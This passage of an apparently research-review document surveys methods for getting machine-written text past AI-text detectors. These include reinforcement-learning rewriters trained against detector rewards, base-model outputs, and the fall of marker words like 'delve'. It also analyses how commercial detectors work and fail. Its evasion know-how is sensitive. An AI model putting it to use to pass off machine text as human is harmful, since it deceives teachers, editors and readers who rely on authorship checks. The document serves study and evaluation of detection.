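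Five human raters judged each pair of articles, one real and one machine-written. A majority picked out the original Llama's article in 52% of pairs, which is close to guessing. After training on the chosen pairs, this rose to 70% for Llama but fell from 79% to 65% for Gemma. Each figure comes from 100 article pairs, and the raters agreed with one another very little, but the training that got Llama's articles past Binoculars probably made them easier for people to spot.

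## Rewriting models trained by reinforcement learning

Someone who has a machine-written text but no access to the model that wrote it can have a second model rewrite it. Several researchers have trained models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a passage, a detector scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce versions like those scored as more human. Nicks and colleagues' preference training used a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the detector keeps scoring new output as the model changes. Training can therefore exploit weaknesses in the detector that the model's original style would never have exposed.

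A rewriting model can also evade a detector by changing what the text says or by leaving most of it out. Most of these systems therefore also reward similarity to the source.

### Perplexity before and after rewriting

*AuthorMist* has the simplest design. It describes six copies of a small language model, each trained with one detector's verdict as the reward and a KL penalty. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) rewarded evasion of two detectors at once, Fast-DetectGPT and OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier, and gave a much smaller reward for similarity to the source. DEPO, the method in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, maximises evasion of one detector while keeping average similarity above a fixed minimum.

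*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (Zheng, 2026) presents DIAL, a system that rewrites Chinese text using a technique called flow matching. DIAL represents a passage as a series of vectors, adds random noise to them, and removes the noise in small steps, aiming for human-style text with the same content. Adding more noise produces a heavier rewrite. DIAL learned mainly from 436,000 pairs of texts, each a human original and a language model's rewrite of it, and the detector's score was only an auxiliary reward.

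The table shows average or typical perplexities. Scoring models and test texts differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| System | Scoring model | Human text | Original machine text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorMist | GPT-2 | 50–75 | 25–40 | higher, some at 300–400 |
| StealthRL | GPT-2 | | 26.7 | 148.7 |
| DEPO | Qwen3-4B | | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| DIAL, heaviest rewrite | Chinese GPT-2 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 21.2 |

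AuthorMist's results depended on which detector supplied the reward. The version trained against Winston produced texts with perplexities distributed much like those of human text. The versions trained against Originality and HelloSimpleAI, an open-source detector, produced texts with perplexities of 300 to 400. The paper presents the increase in perplexity as mimicry of human writing, but these values were at least four times the human median.

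The increase may not be a stable property of the model either. Ranganath and Ramesh ran the Originality version on other texts and took its first rewrite of each, whereas the original tests used the best of eight. GPT-2 perplexity fell from 26.7 to 18.9, but Binoculars' AUROC also fell, from 0.71 to 0.56. Rewrites can therefore get past a likelihood detector even when they are more predictable on average than the original texts.

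DIAL overshot human perplexity by less. The original machine text was below the human level, and DIAL's rewrites are above it but closer. Zheng calls the excess desirable because detectors exploit low perplexity. That explains why higher perplexity might help evasion, but not why it would make the text more human.

Perplexity doesn't seem to have determined whether DIAL's rewrites evaded detection. With the lightest rewriting, perplexity was highest (30.1), but only 30% of texts evaded the training detector. With the heaviest, perplexity was 21.2 and 95% evaded it. When Zheng removed the detector reward, evasion was still 92% and perplexity rose to 26.1, so the reward had moved perplexity towards the human value. The detector still influenced the version without the reward, because Zheng had used it to select the training pairs.

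DEPO left perplexity almost unchanged, at 20.6, while plain paraphrasing lowered it to 16.3. The paper takes this as a sign of human-like variation. But the original text was machine-written, and without a perplexity figure for human text, we can't tell whether 20.6 is close to human writing.

### Averages that hide overshooting

Ranganath and Ramesh tested StealthRL on about 15,000 human and 15,000 machine texts. They held out two detectors, Binoculars and a trained classifier released with the MAGE benchmark.

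| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, StealthRL | Caught at 1% false positives, original | Caught, StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (in the reward) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (in the reward) | 0.66 | 0.09 | 39% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars (held out) | 0.71 | 0.06 | 37% | 0.2% |
| MAGE (held out) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 84% | 9% |

The StealthRL paper describes Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as driven close to random chance, but their AUROCs actually fell well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the two scores would separate the rewrites from human text with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.94, much better than the detectors did on the unmodified text.

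Binoculars was also a weak test of transfer, because it measures nearly the same thing as Fast-DetectGPT. MAGE is a more informative test, and the rewriting did weaken it. Its AUROC stayed high, but it missed 91% of the rewrites at a cut-off strict enough for accusing people.

The size of the overshoot is hard to predict from the reward alone. In a smaller development test, a model trained with the same reward weights had a perplexity of only 31.7 and wrote much better. Results on these four public detectors also don't show what would happen with commercial ones. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that, on current commercial detectors, StealthRL offered a worse trade-off between evading detection and preserving meaning than the paper's own method.

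The average result for AuthorMist's best version hides the same problem. The table gives AUROC on 300 human-written news summaries and machine versions of them.

| Detector | Before rewriting | Rewriter trained against OpenAI's classifier | Rewriter trained against Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| HelloSimpleAI | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
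| Sapling | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Originality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Winston | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

No single detector scored close to 0.5, so the mean of 0.49 does not indicate a near-perfect match. Reading each detector's score in whichever direction works better raises the mean to 0.81, slightly below the 0.86 for the unmodified texts. At the detectors' usual cut-offs, 95% of the rewrites passed as human. The scores still contained most of the evidence of machine origin, but a user would have to know which detectors' scores to reverse.

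In the middle column, training against OpenAI's classifier unexpectedly raised that classifier's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.77. The classifier had flagged none of the machine texts before training, so the reward had little room to improve, and the rewriting probably added traces of its own.

These cross-detector figures may also overstate AuthorMist's performance. Out of eight rewrites, the system kept the one with the lowest average detector score, and if that average covered all six detectors, none of them was truly held out.

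### The reward detector shapes the evasion

The DEPO experiments avoid the averaging problem by reporting how far AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction, so a smaller distance always means less separation. The researchers trained one version against MAGE and another against RADAR, the classifier hardened against paraphrasing, and tested both on texts from the RAID benchmark.

| Detector | Before | Trained against MAGE | Before | Trained against RADAR |
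|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| RADAR | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Binoculars | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Each version was best at evading the detector used to reward it in training. MAGE missed 86% of the MAGE version's rewrites, compared with 19% of the RADAR version's. RADAR missed 65% of the MAGE version's rewrites and 95% of the RADAR version's. The RADAR comparison is less clear, because RADAR had already missed 44% of the unmodified texts in one test and only 10% in the other. The two versions also learned from different texts, but a further comparison on two datasets showed the same pattern on both.

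Both versions also evaded detectors outside the reward, but not always by matching human scores. The MAGE version raised evasion of RoBERTa from 30% to 99%, while the distance of RoBERTa's AUROC from 0.5 grew from 0.27 to 0.33. The only plausible reading is that AUROC fell from about 0.77 to about 0.17. RoBERTa's score therefore separated the rewrites from human text better than before, even though its usual cut-off caught almost none of them. The distance from 0.5 measures how much evidence remains, but it can't show on its own whether a rewrite fell short of the human value or went past it.

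DIAL's transfer results look even stronger, with at least 99% of its heaviest rewrites evading each of three held-out detectors. Two of those detectors were already weak. Swapping in synonyms got 0% of texts past the training detector, but 85% past one of the weak detectors and 58% past the other, an earlier version of the training detector. The third detector provides better evidence of transfer because it caught 88% of the synonym-swapped texts but only 1% of DIAL's rewrites. Zheng reports evasion at fixed cut-offs, which does not show whether the rewrites' scores on the held-out detectors matched those of human text or overshot them.

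### Evasion through simpler language

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Residuals of Humanity*, trained a model to write texts from a prompt instead of rewriting existing ones. They entered their system, SHADE, in a competition to get past detectors that entrants couldn't see, so they trained a RoBERTa classifier on the previous year's data as a surrogate and used its output as the reward. The surrogate classified 65 of SHADE's 66 texts as human, compared with 1 of 66 from the Llama model without this training.

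Those figures are based on up to ten attempts per text. With a single attempt, SHADE's rate was 59%, so much of its success came from selecting outputs rather than from a change in how the model usually writes.

| Property | Untrained model | SHADE |
|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 551 | 374 |
| Sentences per text | 22.4 | 13.8 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Words used only once, as a share | 0.34 | 0.26 |
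| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Repeated three-word sequences | 4% | 11% |

Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that SHADE evades the surrogate by simplifying its language. The vocabulary figures probably understate the change, since the share of distinct words fell even though SHADE's texts are a third shorter, which would normally raise that share. The simplification seems to be in word choice rather than sentence length, since dividing words by sentences gives about 27 words per sentence, up from 25.

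Repetition alone doesn't explain the evasion. Another version of the model repeated three-word sequences about twice as often as SHADE but evaded the surrogate less often, at a rate of 80%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found a simplification similar to SHADE's in a commercial humanizer, which lowered detector scores largely by reducing academic and technical vocabulary.

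There are no perplexity figures for SHADE and no human values for the properties in the table, so we can't tell which properties matched human text and which overshot it. Less varied text tends to be more predictable, though, so SHADE may well have moved in the opposite direction from StealthRL, which would make its texts easier for a perplexity detector to catch. In the competition, SHADE and a sister version came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the field, so its near-perfect score against one detector carried over only in part.

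The DEPO paper's sample outputs give more direct evidence that a detector can classify text as human even when it doesn't read like human prose. The samples all rewrite a news item about Emma Twigg, a rower whom Snoop Dogg wrongly congratulated on winning Olympic gold. One experimental version, trained with a fixed mix of rewards, received a human score of 1.000 even though its rewrite ended with a stray note praising the result as a "coherent, and natural-sounding version". Another, trained only for evasion, also scored 1.000 with a sentence that trails off into "finished 20th, not won, gold". Several samples have scattered commas and interjections, possibly because the detector rewarded them.

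There is more reason to call DIAL's writing human-like, because most of its training consisted of reconstructing real human texts. Four native speakers rated its rewrites of 100 passages on a scale from 1 to 5. Heavier rewriting raised the score for humanness from 3.5 to 4.0, but lowered fluency from 4.0 to 3.8 and content preservation from 4.1 to 3.7. The raters didn't score real human texts, so the 4.0 can't be compared with a score for human writing.

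Zheng also showed that a document's overall detector score can be misleading. DIAL rewrote selected passages in 50 long machine-written documents to reach a target score of 30%, and their average score came to 30.5%. A reader might take such a score to mean that a person wrote most of the document, although a machine wrote all of it.

### What similarity scores miss

Researchers usually check whether rewriting preserves meaning by measuring embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. AuthorMist's median was above 0.94 for every version, but according to the paper, the rewriting sometimes altered the meaning, particularly in technical passages. StealthRL scored 0.90, which also seems close.

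StealthRL did much worse on a stricter test of whether its rewrites preserved meaning. Ranganath and Ramesh used a model that estimates whether one text implies another, ran it in both directions and kept the lower result. Plain paraphrases averaged 0.97 and StealthRL's rewrites 0.32. In the Twigg example, StealthRL kept the opening sentence about the race and dropped the rest, including the mistaken congratulations that were the point of the story. The remaining text was true and on topic, which is probably why an embedding can miss the loss. Cutting text also leaves a detector less text to analyze, so some of StealthRL's evasion may come from omission.

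DEPO uses BERTScore, a finer measure than embedding similarity, which matches the two texts token by token. The paper tested both measures on 143 pairs of sentences in which a small edit changed the meaning. When the edit swapped who did what to whom, embedding similarity fell by 0.5% and BERTScore by 6.1%. That is still not sensitive enough for the way DEPO uses BERTScore, because a sentence with the winner and loser of a match reversed scored 0.92, above DEPO's minimum of 0.85. The minimum also applies to the average over many texts, so individual rewrites can fall below it.

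Neither measure checks particular facts. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared numbers, names and quoted passages before and after rewriting by 11 commercial humanizers. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted passages, some of which were only sample phrases, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents.

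A tool can evade detectors while making few such errors. Wang and colleagues found no reliable link across the tools between keeping these details and getting past detectors. They also tested an open humanizer on US government texts, where it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. About three quarters of its rewrites still passed as human, averaged over four detectors set to flag 5% of human texts. However, it reworded at least two thirds of the quotations, despite an instruction in its prompt to leave them unchanged.

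## Marker words such as "delve" after they became known

In early 2024, several studies named words that had become suspiciously common in scientific papers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within weeks, some of those words began to disappear from new papers, while others kept spreading. Thousands of authors could read the published word lists, and no one had trained a model to evade a detector.

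### Estimating AI use from excess words

Epidemiologists measure a pandemic's toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then projected the share for 2024 from the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

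q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, its projected share q for 2024 is 1.6%. If its actual share p is 6%, the excess is 4.4 percentage points, or a ratio p/q of 3.75. The ratio is useful for finding rare words, such as *delves* (28 times its expected share), and the difference for finding common ones, such as *potential* (5.2 points above its expected share).

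By these measures, 2024 had 454 excess words. The highest count during the COVID pandemic was 190, in 2021. Nearly all the pandemic words were about subject matter, like *respiratory* and *remdesivir*. In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

Most AI-edited abstracts don't contain any given marker word, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set. For a set of 291 rarer style words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including *crucial*, *insights* and *within*, it was 13.4 points higher. They averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had gone through a language model.

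It is easy to see why this is a minimum. Let α be the share of abstracts that went through a model, m the share of those that contain a marker word, and Q the share of all other abstracts that contain one. The observed share P is then (1 − α) · Q + α · m, so

P − Q = α · (m − Q)

Since m − Q can't be more than 1, the excess can't be more than α. If authors delete the marker words or new models stop using them, m falls and the excess shrinks, even if just as many people use AI. If people start using the words in their own writing, Q rises above the projection and the excess is no longer a minimum for α.

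*The evolving PubMed landscape* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, raised the further objection that the frequency of other words in PubMed had changed proportionally as much or more. The objection is fair for any single word. *Mash*, for example, became ten times as common, probably because liver specialists adopted MASH as the new name of a disease. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) dealt with such cases by having ChatGPT write scientific abstracts and keeping only the words that ChatGPT also overused, which excluded *mash*. The objection is weaker against hundreds of style words that all rose sharply within two years.

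*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) adapted the method to engineering abstracts and put the AI-influenced share at 15.3% in 2024. It compared 2024 with 2022 rather than with a projection, so the estimate may include some ordinary drift in style.

### Which words fell

Two studies led by Weixin Liang drew attention to marker words in March and April 2024. One listed *pivotal*, *intricate*, *realm* and *showcasing*, and the other listed six adjectives, including *meticulous* and *commendable*. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked these words month by month in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. On average, both groups began to decline in April 2024. *Delve* also fell, after peaking in the first three months of the year. *Significant* and *additionally*,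 which ChatGPT also uses more than people do, kept rising, while *is* and *are*, which it uses less, kept falling.

Full articles show a similar split. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table gives the percentage of articles containing each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
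|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| intricate | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| showcasing | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| pivotal | 4.5 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| underscore | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 21.0 |
| comprehensive | 22.9 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 55.9 |
| enhance | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

The share of *delve* fell by more than half in a year, but the word was still four times as common as in 2022. Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025.

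Across the whole vocabulary, few words have risen and then fallen. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines. It found 796 words that surged after 2022, 71 that rose and then dropped, and 199 that declined, including plain words like *good* and *happen*. An author who avoids *delve* and a few other notorious words therefore addresses only a small part of the change in vocabulary.

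Words go in and out of fashion without AI. To check for this, *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) examined the 100 words whose use changed most in each of nine three-year windows of computer science abstracts. Style words that rose and then fell were far more common in the 2022–2025 window than in any of the eight earlier ones.

### Why "delve" declined

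Geng and Trotta think authors removed the words, either by editing the model's output or by choosing between several versions. Their best evidence is the timing, since the decline began almost as soon as the lists appeared. The decline was also selective and did not extend to *significant* and *additionally*. Geng and Trotta had named both words in April 2024, but their paper had only 11 citations by January 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for the two studies led by Liang. They add that such common words wouldn't make a reader suspicious anyway.

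Publicity can't be the whole explanation, though. *Pivotal* was on one of the well-known lists, but its use in MDPI's articles held steady in 2025. *Underscore* nearly doubled that year, although Kobak and colleagues had singled out *underscores* alongside *delves*. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors keep *underscore* because "these findings underscore the importance" sounds normal in a paper, while *delve* seems less academic. If so, authors mainly remove words that already sound odd to them.

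The second explanation is that newer models use the words less. A December 2024 report by Leiter and colleagues attributed the fall of *delve* to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. That is a good argument about the start of the decline, although GPT-4o wasn't the only new model that spring. It has little bearing on the words' use in 2025.

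Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that the newer models had abandoned *delve* and *intricate*. Preferences also changed for words that weren't known as signs of AI writing. Most of the models overuse *furthermore*, but GPT-5 nano doesn't, and on arXiv the word rose sharply and then returned to near its old trend. *Together* became rarer and then more common, matching the preferences of older models and then newer ones. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the word use of Llama models before and after training on human feedback, and concluded that such preferences probably come from that training. Each new round of training could therefore change them.

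A third possibility is that people changed how they write when not using AI. Some may now avoid *delve* for fear of being taken for a chatbot. But only 0.5% of MDPI articles used the word before ChatGPT, so even if all those writers had stopped using it, that would explain at most 0.5 points of the 2.8-point fall in 2025. Avoidance could explain more only if people had first picked up the word from AI. Kobak and colleagues can't rule out such borrowing but expect it to be small and slow.

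Most likely, authors started the decline and newer models continued it. Drafts would be the best evidence. With a model's output, the submitted version and the model's name, researchers could count how often authors deleted *delve* and how often the model never wrote it. Without drafts, they could compare words that one model version overuses equally but that are not equally well known as signs of AI writing. Only editing would make the better-known words decline first. Changes in people's own usage should show up in supervised writing or unscripted speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compared conference abstracts with talks on the same papers, though speakers can also read from a script that AI helped write.

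The decline of a marker word doesn't mean that people are using AI less. Jagadeesan and colleagues modelled authors who decide how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit afterwards, when a detector penalises one feature of the text. In their analysis, the detector never makes the feature more common, but under some conditions it leads some authors to use the language model more. The detector would also flag these authors' own prose, so they have to edit out the feature either way and might as well benefit from what the language model does better. This is a mathematical possibility, and the researchers don't estimate how many real authors behave this way.

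### Tortured phrases

Authors were disguising text by changing its words long before ChatGPT. Plagiarism checkers look for wording that matches earlier publications, so some people ran copied papers through software that replaced words with synonyms. This got the text past simple checkers but mangled its technical terms. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law* lists "irregular woodland" for *random forest*, "gullible Bayes" for *naive Bayes* and "talk affirmation" for *speech recognition*.

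*Tortured phrases* (2021) named these expressions and searched the scientific literature for 30 of them. Cabanac and colleagues then built the Problematic Paper Screener, which scans publications for known examples. The expressions also appear outside technical fields. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) draws on examples that a political scientist had flagged in social science articles.

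The software reduced one statistic, overlap with earlier papers, to the level of original work, but in doing so it created phrases that a specialist would almost never write. Those phrases were a much stronger sign of misconduct than the overlap had been. Unlike *delve*, a handful of them can justify investigating a single paper. A person still has to check each flag. For example, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about the problem, quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expected the screener to flag it.

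An author who deletes *delve* usually leaves no such trace, because a person or a language model can pick a replacement that fits. Language Log predicted in 2023 that language models would take over producing fake papers and so eliminate the main source of tortured phrases. That would remove the signal from new papers, but anyone can still search for it in old ones.

### Why estimates for a whole corpus hold up better

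When *delve* appears in an MDPI article from 2025, Thelwall and Kousha's figures imply a 78% chance that it came from a language model, assuming AI caused the whole increase in the word's use since 2021. An editor who accused the writer on that evidence would be wrong about one time in five. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 90%, so the word has become weaker evidence as its use has declined. For *enhance*, the figure is only 57%. Looking for *delve* would also miss nearly everyone who used AI, since 98% of the 2025 articles don't contain it.

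Likelihood detectors don't solve the problem. When Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise arXiv abstracts, Binoculars gave the revised versions nearly the same scores as the originals. The average Binoculars score for real abstracts also stayed flat from 2018 to 2025, although word frequencies changed visibly over that period.

An estimate of AI use across a whole corpus can tolerate many errors on single documents, as long as the error rate is known and stable, because it doesn't need to identify which papers used AI. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) estimated how much of each abstract came from AI for projects funded by KAKENHI, a Japanese grant programme. It rated 13.7% of abstracts from fiscal 2022 as at least half AI-generated, even though hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT then, so its estimates would be indefensible as verdicts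 on individual researchers.

By 2026, the share of abstracts flagged had risen to 37.3%. If the method still wrongly flags 13.7% of human abstracts, at least 27% of the 2026 abstracts must involve AI, because (0.373 − 0.137) / (1 − 0.137) ≈ 0.27. About a quarter of the flagged abstracts would be human, and the calculation cannot identify them. A separate trained detector gave different levels but the same pattern over time, with little change until 2024 and a steep rise in 2026.

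Corpus estimates can also use a wider choice of words. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) deliberately used words that had kept rising in frequency after the publicity of spring 2024. Gray counted papers that contained at least two of eight such words, and took the fastest annual growth between 2016 and 2022 as the normal rate. About 730,000 more papers than expected met the test in 2024, or 12.2% of the total. The same calculation with pairs of colour words, which AI use should not make more common, gave −0.1%.

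These methods still depend on an accurate baseline. If people adopt AI's vocabulary, subtracting 2022 word frequencies will overstate AI use. A fixed list of marker words will understate it as models change. Geng, Dong and Poibeau therefore treat each month's abstracts as a mixture of human text and the output of several models, and look for the shares that best reproduce the observed word frequencies. This requires samples from the models authors are using.

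Words that AI avoids may remain a useful signal the longest. Gray points out that an author can easily find and replace a suspicious word, but that adding missing words naturally is harder. In Korean journal abstracts, a plain verb meaning "look into" appeared in 6.8% of abstracts in 2020 and 1.3% in 2026, about a quarter of its projected level, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). To hide that change, authors would have to notice that the verb was missing and put it back where a Korean researcher would once have used it.

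## Commercial detectors tested on base models and humanized text

Schools and journals usually need a verdict on one document, not an estimate for a whole field. GPTZero and Pangram, two of the best-known companies selling such verdicts, use trained detectors instead of a perplexity threshold. A trained detector can draw on many features, so a generator can't evade it just by raising the average surprisal of its text. But the detector depends on its training examples and may fail on text that doesn't resemble them. Researchers have found that detectors have trouble with the output of base models and with machine text rewritten by a humanizer.

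### What the detectors learn

GPTZero's website still lists perplexity and burstiness among the factors detectors commonly look for, but the company's technical report, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a neural network trained on labelled documents. These come from a database of more than 28 million documents, mostly news and web articles. The machine-written texts come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and from open models.

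The network sorts each document into one of three classes (human, AI or mixed) and also scores every sentence. Training minimises a combined error:

L = L_document + α · L_sentence

Here α sets how much the sentence errors count. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in ordinary detectors, where a score of 50% could mean that AI wrote half the document or that the classification is uncertain. The AI class has three subclasses, including human writing that AI has polished. GPTZero changes low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts to human ones to limit false accusations.

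A network trained this way can easily learn incidental differences between the human and machine texts. In one public dataset, the human papers are all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine versions have normal formatting. A classifier could score well on this dataset by checking for capital letters, so GPTZero's developers look for such differences and remove them before training.

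In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) reject perplexity partly because famous human texts appear many times in a language model's training data, which makes them highly predictable. They instead train a classifier and run the first version over a large pool of human writing. For each human text that it wrongly flags, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same subject and of similar length. Both texts go into the training data for the next version. Because they share a topic, the classifier can't use topic to tell them apart and has to rely on other differences.

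More recent versions also estimate how much AI contributed to a document. Pangram 4, released in 2026, labels each stretch of text as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. Pangram also trained simple classifiers on the internal values of version 3.3.2's network. Using values from after the second layer, they distinguished human from AI text with 83% accuracy, which the company compares to what word counts alone can do. By layer 24, accuracy on the small test set was 100%. The later layers therefore add information that the early layers lack, though the experiment doesn't identify it.

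In theory, a classifier trained on equal numbers of human and machine texts learns to estimate

g(x) / ( g(x) + h(x) )

where h(x) is the probability of the text under human writing and g(x) is its probability under the mixture of generators in the training data. This is the likelihood ratio in another form. It includes the human term that perplexity leaves out. But g covers only the generators in the training data. If another generator writes texts that people might well write and the known generators rarely would, the score will come out as human.

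### Results on ordinary AI text

Adam and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast write 1,000 texts in each of five genres and paired them with 1,000 human texts. They set Binoculars to flag 1% of human texts and used the commercial detectors' verdicts unchanged.

| Genre | AUROC, Binoculars | Caught by Binoculars | Caught by Pangram 3.1 | Caught by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
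| Scientific abstracts | 0.40 | 0% | 87% | 99% |
| Creative writing | 0.82 | 22% | 96% | 97% |
| Essays | 0.84 | 42% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Paper reviews | 0.49 | 2% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Product reviews | 0.55 | 1% | 89% | 98% |

GPTZero ran this test on texts it had generated with its own prompts, so its lead over Pangram deserves little weight. The gap between the trained detectors and Binoculars is much more credible, because *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports the same gap on 400 answers written by Claude Opus 5. Pangram 4 labelled 76% of them as AI and another 7% as mixed, while Binoculars flagged none at its published cut-off.

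Outside tests also support a low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two. An open detector had flagged 1,593 pages in the control sample, and Pangram flagged none of those. Replacing perplexity with a trained detector has therefore largely worked on text that comes straight from a current chat assistant.

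### Why base models look human

A base model's training goal is to match human text. The model, g, learns by minimising its average surprisal on human writing, h, and that average has two parts:

average surprisal = H(h) + KL(h‖g)

H(h) is the entropy of human writing, which training can't change. Training can therefore lower the total only by lowering the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model's distribution equals the human one. This also affects how often the model uses individual words. Suppose people write *delve* once in 10,000 tokens, but the model gives it an average probability of two in 10,000 over the same passages. Lowering that token's score slightly everywhere would reduce the average surprisal, so training lowers it until the two rates match.

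This agreement holds when people wrote the context. When a model continues from its own words, small errors can build up, which may be why Holtzman and colleagues found that pure samples from GPT-2 had nearly twice the perplexity of human text. A base model can therefore be close to human writing word by word and still produce text with higher perplexity.

Instruction tuning instead trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Any habit that tends to raise ratings becomes more common, whether or not people write that way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes research in which the grammatical differences from human text were largest for instruction-tuned models. Language models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. They also used more nouns formed from verbs and adjectives, and GPT-4o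 used the passive without an agent half as often as people do.

In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested whether commercial detectors respond to this difference. They had several models continue the first sentence of each of 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages, then submitted only the continuations to GPTZero and Pangram. The table gives the average probability of human authorship for continuations of the human-written sentences.

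| Generator | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for another model, Qwen3-8B, and for AI-written openings, although human openings made the continuations look slightly more human. Nobody had adjusted the base models to evade detection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors mainly track the effects of instruction tuning and the surrounding text, rather than a property that all machine text shares. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they trained the instruction-tuned models further on educational web pages, using plain next-token prediction and no detector. The models' continuations regained much of the human-likeness that instruction tuning had removed. Model size and architecture stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

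A narrower explanation also fits: the detectors may have seen few base models in training. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that GPTZero generalises poorly to "lower quality LLMs like GPT-2, OPT". Both are base models, so their lack of instruction tuning may matter as much as their quality. According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram acknowledges that base-model text is outside the scope of its detector.

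The narrower explanation leaves room for detectors to improve. Dubois and colleagues trained classifiers that could recognise a small base model's text, at least when the human articles in the comparison came from familiar sources. A detector can therefore learn some of the differences, though doing so may produce more false positives.

Pangram 4 already catches some base-model text. Dhingra and Pruthi had six base models continue 30 openings each, and measured the share of the text that Pangram attributed to AI:

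| Base model | Average Pangram 4 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.03 |

The larger model scored lower in both families where Dhingra and Pruthi tested two sizes, as expected if models write more like humans as they get better at predicting human text. They suspect that Qwen3 scores highest because its developers put a lot of synthetic, assistant-like text into its early training. If so, "base model" is becoming a less reliable label, and some new base models may be easier to detect than old ones. But thirty texts per model is a small sample. We also can't tell from these results whether Pangram improved after the test by Xu and colleagues, because an AI agent wrote these openings.

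### An agent that borrows a base model's words

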